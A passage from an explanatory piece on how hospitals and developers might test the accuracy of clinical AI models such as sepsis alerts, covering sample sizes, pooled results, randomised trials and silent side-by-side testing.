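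The comparison favours testing for a large hospital group with its own data analysts. Small hospitals have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts trial had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If a model caught 60% of those, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Such hospitals would do better to pool their results with similar ones and use a short local trial mainly to check that the data feeds work and the number of alerts is manageable. The developer profits from every installation and can run the same analysis at many sites, so it could pay for much of this, provided that someone independent checks the results.

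Randomised trials cost the most and take the longest. MASAI's final results came almost five years after it enrolled its first participants. It would make little sense to ask every hospital to run one, but a model that hundreds of hospitals use could easily justify several.

Testing is also easier before a hospital depends on a model. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run the old and new versions silently side by side, but they couldn't because the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.
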